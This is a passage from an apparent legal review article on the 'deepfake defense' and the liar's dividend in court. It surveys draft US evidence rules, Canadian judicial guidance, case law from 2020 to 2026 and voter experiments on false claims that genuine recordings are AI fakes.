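The committee's draft resembles her revised version. Under the text the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published in May, a party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication"; the claim alone would not trigger an inquiry. If the party does so, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

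The first step protects people with genuine recordings from having to defend every one. But the draft leaves open whether a sworn denial by the person in the recording would be enough. If so, a dishonest litigant can pass the test by lying under oath, but if more is required, somebody like Sims may need an expert before the judge will look into the matter.

The draft would do little to stop lawyers from insinuating that evidence is fake. It requires notice before trial only from a party that intends to present evidence of fabrication, so a lawyer who has no such evidence need not give notice. It also governs only whether jurors see the disputed item. Unlike Delfino's 2023 proposal, it includes no instruction telling jurors to accept the judge's view.

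In the accompanying note, the committee acknowledges that the draft does not directly address the liar's dividend, but argues that judges can already deal with it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, they can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse jurors. The committee cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the case. For lawyers' arguments, the committee relies on courts' inherent power and cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel had argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

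*Lee* is a better answer to Delfino than the general reply that lawyers already have ethical duties, because it shows a judge acting on an oral argument about fake video without a special rule. Delfino had doubted judges would do this. But the remedy took away the client's victory rather than punishing the lawyer, and it came after the trial. In a criminal case that would be too late, because the Constitution's ban on double jeopardy prevents a retrial after an acquittal, so a prosecutor has to stop a baseless deepfake argument before the verdict.

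The committee concluded in May 2026 that no amendment on deepfakes was warranted "at least for now", but it planned to keep the draft ready in case that changed. It relied partly on a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, in which only fifteen respondents had dealt with deepfake issues. The survey covered 931 judges, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026), which puts the share below 2 percent. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* adds that an unsupported deepfake objection would fail in most federal courtrooms.

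These results are a good reason not to rush a new authentication rule. They are weaker evidence about Delfino's main concern, because judges may not remember a passing remark in a closing argument as a deepfake issue.

The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15, 2026, along with a symposium that month. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil court rules, described its purpose as evaluating whether the draft rules on AI evidence were necessary. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is real, IBTimes UK reported. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported, however, that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Neither of Delfino's versions of Rule 901(c) has become law, and the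 committee's proposal is still a draft.

### The states, the bar and Canada

States have acted mainly against false material that lawyers themselves submit to a court. Louisiana amended its Code of Civil Procedure in 2025 to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. Matthewman notes that Florida's Supreme Court changed a rule so that anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities cited in it exist. Neither measure covers a lawyer who falsely calls the other side's genuine video a fake. Esquire Solutions reported in 2025 that study groups in New York, California and Texas had each suggested leaving policy on deepfake evidence to the courts for now.

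The American Bar Association's formal opinion on generative AI, issued in July 2024, concerns lawyers' own use of the tools and interprets the Model Rules without amending them. In March 2025 Delfino was still calling on judges, legislators and bar regulators to address the ethical questions that deepfakes raise. In a milder Law360 column that July, she asked regulators and courts to "continue to hold lawyers to ethical standards" when they present such evidence, and did not repeat her request for a new Model Rule.

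Mach (2026) reported in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the council released its guidance for judges in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the council distinguishes fabricated evidence from false claims that genuine evidence is fabricated, which it calls the "deepfake defence." Under the guidance, judges should neither accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand, and should decide based on the rest of the evidence. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law.

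## How the deepfake defense has fared in court and in experiments, to late 2026

Judges have mostly rejected claims that a recording might be a deepfake. Typically a defendant points out that AI can fabricate recordings, and the judge looks for some sign that it fabricated this one and finds none. But there have been few cases. In September 2024, Diamantis and colleagues searched the legal database Westlaw for every U.S. state or federal case that mentioned deepfakes and found only twenty.

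### American rulings, 2020 to 2023

*People v. Foreman*, a 2020 decision by an Illinois appeals court, is an early example of the deepfake defense. The defendant argued that poorly authenticated recordings are inherently suspect now that deepfakes exist and audio is easy to manipulate, but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the recordings in the case. The court refused to hold that "recent technological advancements" make all recordings suspect, and saw no problem with admitting these, since nothing suggested tampering.

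A Michigan defendant made a more specific claim in *People v. Smith* (2021), alleging that social media posts in evidence included deepfake photos. An appeals court held that admitting the posts was within the trial judge's discretion. According to NAPCO, the court in Joshua Doolin's January 6 trial also admitted the YouTube videos he had objected to beforehand.

In *Pittman v. Commonwealth*, decided in April 2023, a Virginia appeals court remarked that there was no evidence "or contention" that raised the possibility of a deepfake. The case sometimes appears in lists of failed deepfake claims, including the one in *Deepest Fakes*, but the court wasn't rejecting such a claim. More importantly, the court quoted a 1990 Virginia decision to explain that when there is only speculation about tampering, a judge may admit the evidence and let any remaining doubt "go to the weight". That leaves the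 doubt to the jury, which is what worries Delfino.

The best-known American ruling came in a civil case. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and his family sued in California. They had a video of Elon Musk making claims about Autopilot's safety, and asked Tesla to admit that it was authentic. According to Mitchell, Tesla refused, arguing that Musk is famous and people might target him with deepfakes. The company did not claim that this video was fake or offer any evidence that it was, although it could have asked Musk whether the video was authentic.

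The judge wrote in April 2023 that, on Tesla's reasoning, any famous person could "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deepfake". She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about what he had said. Tesla settled with the family in 2024, just before trial, so no jury heard the argument.

In another civil case, *Valenti v. Dfinity*, the defense sought to disqualify the plaintiff's attorney over remarks he had made on video. The plaintiff's side responded with an expert report alleging that the videos were deepfakes, which was far more support than Tesla had offered. The court still sided with the defense and took the allegation as a further sign that the plaintiff's counsel was "heavily invested in protecting its own interests" at the expense of the class of investors it represented.

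Not every judge has examined the recording itself closely. In *USA v. Khalilian*, the defense tried to exclude a recording of threats because someone could have faked the voice. Prosecutors proposed calling a witness who knew the defendant's voice to testify that the recording sounded like him. "That's probably enough to get it in," the judge replied. Mitchell objects that a good voice clone would pass the same test. The judge was applying the ordinary threshold for authentication, which is low, so a deepfake claim that fails to keep a recording out may still be correct.

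### Canada and Iowa, 2024 to 2026

Canadian judges have said more about what a deepfake claim would need. *R. v. MD*, a 2024 sexual assault case in Alberta, depended partly on a conversation the complainant had recorded on her phone. The defense suggested that AI might have created it. The judge called this "entirely speculative" and listed the missing evidence, as AI Justice Atlas' *Canada* (2026) recounts. There was no evidence that the complainant knew how to use such technology, knew anyone who did, or had done anything like it before. There was also no evidence that such a conversation could be faked, that she had a particular motive to fake it, or that forensic analysis pointed to fabrication. The judge considered the recording alongside the other evidence and found the defendant guilty.

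Meeting every item on that list would be demanding for a defendant, but any one of them would have been a start. In a Quebec fraud case the same year, *R. c. Azubuike*, the defense found a witness to support its suggestion that AI had cloned the voices in recorded phone calls. The judge ruled that the witness was not a qualified expert in voice cloning. A jury later convicted the defendant, but the verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought about cloned voices, or whether they heard the idea at all.

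*R. v. Medow* (2025) is the fullest Canadian discussion of the deepfake defense. Ontario prosecutors charged Medow with impersonating, obstructing and assaulting a police officer after he became involved in another driver's traffic stop. The officer's body and car cameras recorded the whole encounter. Medow, who had no lawyer, suggested that the footage was altered or even a deepfake. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), he linked this claim to an alleged police conspiracy to frame him. The only alteration he could point to was a blur over the other driver's face.

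Justice Brock Jones accepted without proof that convincing deepfake tools are widespread, citing *R. v. Cheng*, an Ontario decision from earlier in 2025, for treating this as common knowledge. A defendant therefore doesn't need an expert to testify that deepfakes exist, but this doesn't help show that a particular video is one. Jones held that "mere speculation" by an accused person was not enough to keep the footage out or "to diminish its weight". The holding on weight is unusual. Judges of the Ontario Court of Justice sit without juries, so Jones was deciding how far to believe the footage as well as whether to admit it.

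Jones was uneasy about how this affects people like Medow. Most defendants without lawyers can't afford an expert either, and he warned that if fakes keep improving, the hearing at which a court tests digital evidence could become "meaningless". He suggested that prosecutors may sometimes have to provide more than an officer's testimony. An Ontario appeals judge had already said in 2021 that some kinds of digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate them (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, 2026).

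The Canadian Judicial Council drew on both Ontario decisions in its October 2026 guidance against accepting or dismissing such claims too readily. According to Lee, the council wanted to explain how existing evidence law applies now that fakes are cheap to make. In criminal cases, the familiar tools include authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination. The advice is sensible, but *Medow* shows how hard it is to avoid both errors, because a defendant with a true claim of fabrication and no money might have nothing more to offer the court than Medow did.

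The most authoritative American ruling so far, *State v. Amyda*, came that same month. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. Police never found the recording device and could not establish the video's digital history. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the video was made. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which bars a copy if there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity.

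The Iowa Supreme Court rejected both arguments on October 9, 2026, and upheld the conviction. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court held the woman's detailed identification was enough to authenticate the video. The court rejected the second argument because the defendant's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and speculation did not raise a genuine question. The court acknowledged that convincing fakes are a growing risk. Its holdings cover whether the jury could see the video and don't decide what a lawyer may say about it in closing argument.

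### Failed claims and dishonest ones

Nobody seems to have sanctioned a lawyer in any of these cases for calling a recording a deepfake. The litigant in *Medow* represented himself, and nobody in *Pittman* had made the claim. In *Valenti* the deepfake allegation hurt the plaintiff's counsel, but the dispute was over whether the firm could stay in the case.

The absence of sanctions fits Delfino's view that judges are reluctant to punish lawyers for what they say, but it would also fit if the lawyers had done nothing wrong. A judge can call a claim speculative because there is no evidence for it, without finding that the lawyer knew it was false. The lawyer in *Amyda* had real gaps to point to, since the police had neither the device nor the file's history, and a competent defense lawyer would have raised them.

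Challenges to authenticity sometimes succeed. In 2014, a police officer was tried in Ontario for assaulting a protester with a baton at a G20 summit in Toronto. The prosecution had a photograph that seemed to show him about to strike her, but it came from a website, most of its metadata was gone, and nobody claimed to have taken it. Both sides called experts. The judge excluded the photograph because the prosecution could not show that it was what it seemed to be, and nobody had to prove it was fake. The judge also remarked that it would be improper for a lawyer to show a jury such an image before dealing with its authenticity.

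### Successes that would leave no trace

Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that existing rules were adequate, and she still thinks so. In a talk to Stanford students summarized in Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026), she said she knew of no case in which a lawyer had knowingly offered a deepfake as evidence. A few people without lawyers had tried, and judges had caught them on familiar grounds. Of the fifteen federal judges who reported dealing with deepfake issues in the Federal Judicial Center's survey, only five thought rule changes were worth considering.

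By her account, one prediction had come true: parties were claiming, without support, that damaging evidence might be a deepfake. Courts had found these arguments dubious and rejected them.

Pfefferkorn argues that fakes have not appeared because lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false, and those who get caught could lose their licenses or their credibility with the judge. If she is right, this supports part of Delfino's argument, because lawyers are avoiding what the rules clearly forbid but have raised the deepfake defense, which Delfino thinks the rules leave open.

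Delfino's account of how courts respond fits admissibility rulings better than it fits trials. Mitchell calls the results across the few known cases "staggeringly inconsistent" and counts the deepfake questions at Guy Reffitt's trial as a baseless allegation that a court entertained.

The larger difficulty is that successful deepfake defenses would leave almost no record. If a lawyer persuades jurors that a genuine video might be fake and they acquit, the jurors give no reasons and American prosecutors cannot appeal, so there is no opinion on Westlaw. *Foreman*, *Smith*, *Pittman* and *Amyda* are in the law reports because the defendants lost at trial and then appealed. Researchers would therefore find a long list of failures whether the tactic never worked or sometimes did.

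Emily Hazlett, a class action defense lawyer quoted in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026), says that most Canadian cases so far are criminal ones involving the deepfake defense. She warns against taking "false comfort" from the small number of reported cases, because nobody detects a successful deepfake.

A few decisions show how the person weighing the evidence reacted to a deepfake claim. Justice Jones in *Medow* and the judge in *MD* both believed the recordings. In *In re Gabriel H.* (2024), one side argued that videos deserved little or no weight because they "could be" deepfakes, but the New York court gave them great weight, citing clear evidence that they were reliable. In all three cases, though, a judge weighed the evidence, and judges have professional practice at ignoring unsupported arguments.

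### Whether skeptical jurors are a problem

Diamantis and colleagues would not be troubled even if some of these arguments did work on jurors. The group, two law professors and a philosopher, starts from a more pessimistic assumption than Delfino does. They imagine "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which no expert or software can distinguish from genuine recordings. They argue that trials could still work, because people rarely judge a recording by its appearance alone and also consider who made it, what that person had to gain, and whether it fits with everything else they know.

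Their main example is a lawsuit over a collision at an intersection. A stranger was filming her dog doing a trick and caught the crash in the background. She testifies that the video is unchanged and brings her phone to court with the original file still on it. AI could have generated the whole scene, but a lawyer who says only that deepfakes exist can't explain why somebody with no stake in the case would make a false video and then lie about it under oath.

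*Amyda* supports them up to a point. The technical history of the video in that case was missing, but it was authenticated by context, namely a tattoo, a bedroom and a witness who knew both. The collision example, however, is highly favorable to the video. An insinuation of fakery is most likely to work where jurors have the least context, as with images like the enlarged still in Reffitt's trial and anonymous clips posted online.

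The authors also say that courts so far agree with them that an unsupported claim deserves little attention, and they cite *Foreman* and *Pittman*. Those opinions give appeals judges' views on when a recording is admissible, so they can't settle whether an unsupported claim sways jurors.

The article compares deepfakes with internet trolls to address the wider fear that jurors will come to distrust all recordings. People once had reason to trust what strangers told them, then learned that a claim posted online proves little by itself, and now look at who is making it. The authors expect people to learn to judge video the same way. They concede that the present is a "bumpy period" because fakes are multiplying faster than public awareness of them, but they expect jurors to be too trusting for now, which is the opposite of Delfino's worry.

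Pfefferkorn agrees that courts can manage, but she sees a way skepticism could do harm. Some cameras now attach a signed record of a file's origin, using a standard called C2PA, and the ones she had in mind cost about $9,000. Once jurors know that such records exist, a lawyer could encourage them to doubt any video without one, including nearly everything people film on ordinary phones. Jurors would then be less likely to believe poorer witnesses, and could rely on their existing prejudices about them instead.

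### Experiments on voters

The best-known experimental evidence on the liar's dividend comes from politics. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals involving politicians or saw them on video. The researchers varied the politician's response. In some versions he falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, either by stressing that nobody can tell what is true anymore or by rallying his supporters against his opponents. In others he apologized or stayed silent.

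Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician across party lines when participants had read about the scandal. Denying the story also worked better than apologizing or saying nothing. The denials largely failed when participants had seen the scandal on video.

That is discouraging for a lawyer considering a deepfake defense, which nearly always targets a recording. It also gives some support to Diamantis and colleagues, because the denials came with no evidence and most people who watched the video were unmoved. But the experiments compared text with video, so they provide little evidence about sound recordings like the one in *MD* or a blurry still like the one in Reffitt's trial. They also predate the AI video tools of 2025 and 2026, and people who now see convincing fakes every day may find a denial easier to believe.

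An earlier study suggests that belief in video is easier to weaken than this. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not make people better at spotting fakes, but did make them more likely to think the videos were fake, including the real ones.

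The two results are compatible if the effect depends on who raises the doubt. A politician denying his own scandal has an obvious reason to lie, so viewers can discount what he says, whereas a general warning seems to come from somebody with no stake. In court, "my client says this is fake" resembles the denial. Asking an FBI examiner whether she has heard of deepfakes, and whether she checked for them, is closer to the warning, because jurors hear the answer from a government witness. If so, the indirect tactic, which is the hardest to punish, may also be more persuasive. This is a guess based on two studies of voters, which is too little evidence to justify a new rule.

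Several differences between jurors and survey participants should make an unsupported claim that a recording is fake weaker in court. Jurors usually have no party loyalty to the defendant. They hear from witnesses who can vouch for the recording and from an opposing lawyer who can point out that nothing suggests it is fake, and they discuss the evidence with one another before deciding. But other differences could make the claim more effective in court. Participants in the political experiments rated their support for someone rather than deciding whether an event took place, and a criminal juror who is merely unsure about the key video is supposed to acquit.

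A mock-jury experiment could test Delfino's concern more directly. Researchers would show every group the same genuine video and supporting testimony, and vary only whether the defense lawyer says nothing, asks about deepfakes, or asserts that the video is one. They would need to let the groups deliberate and to record individual votes as well as averages. American criminal juries generally have to be unanimous, so a remark that makes only one juror doubt the video can prevent a conviction.
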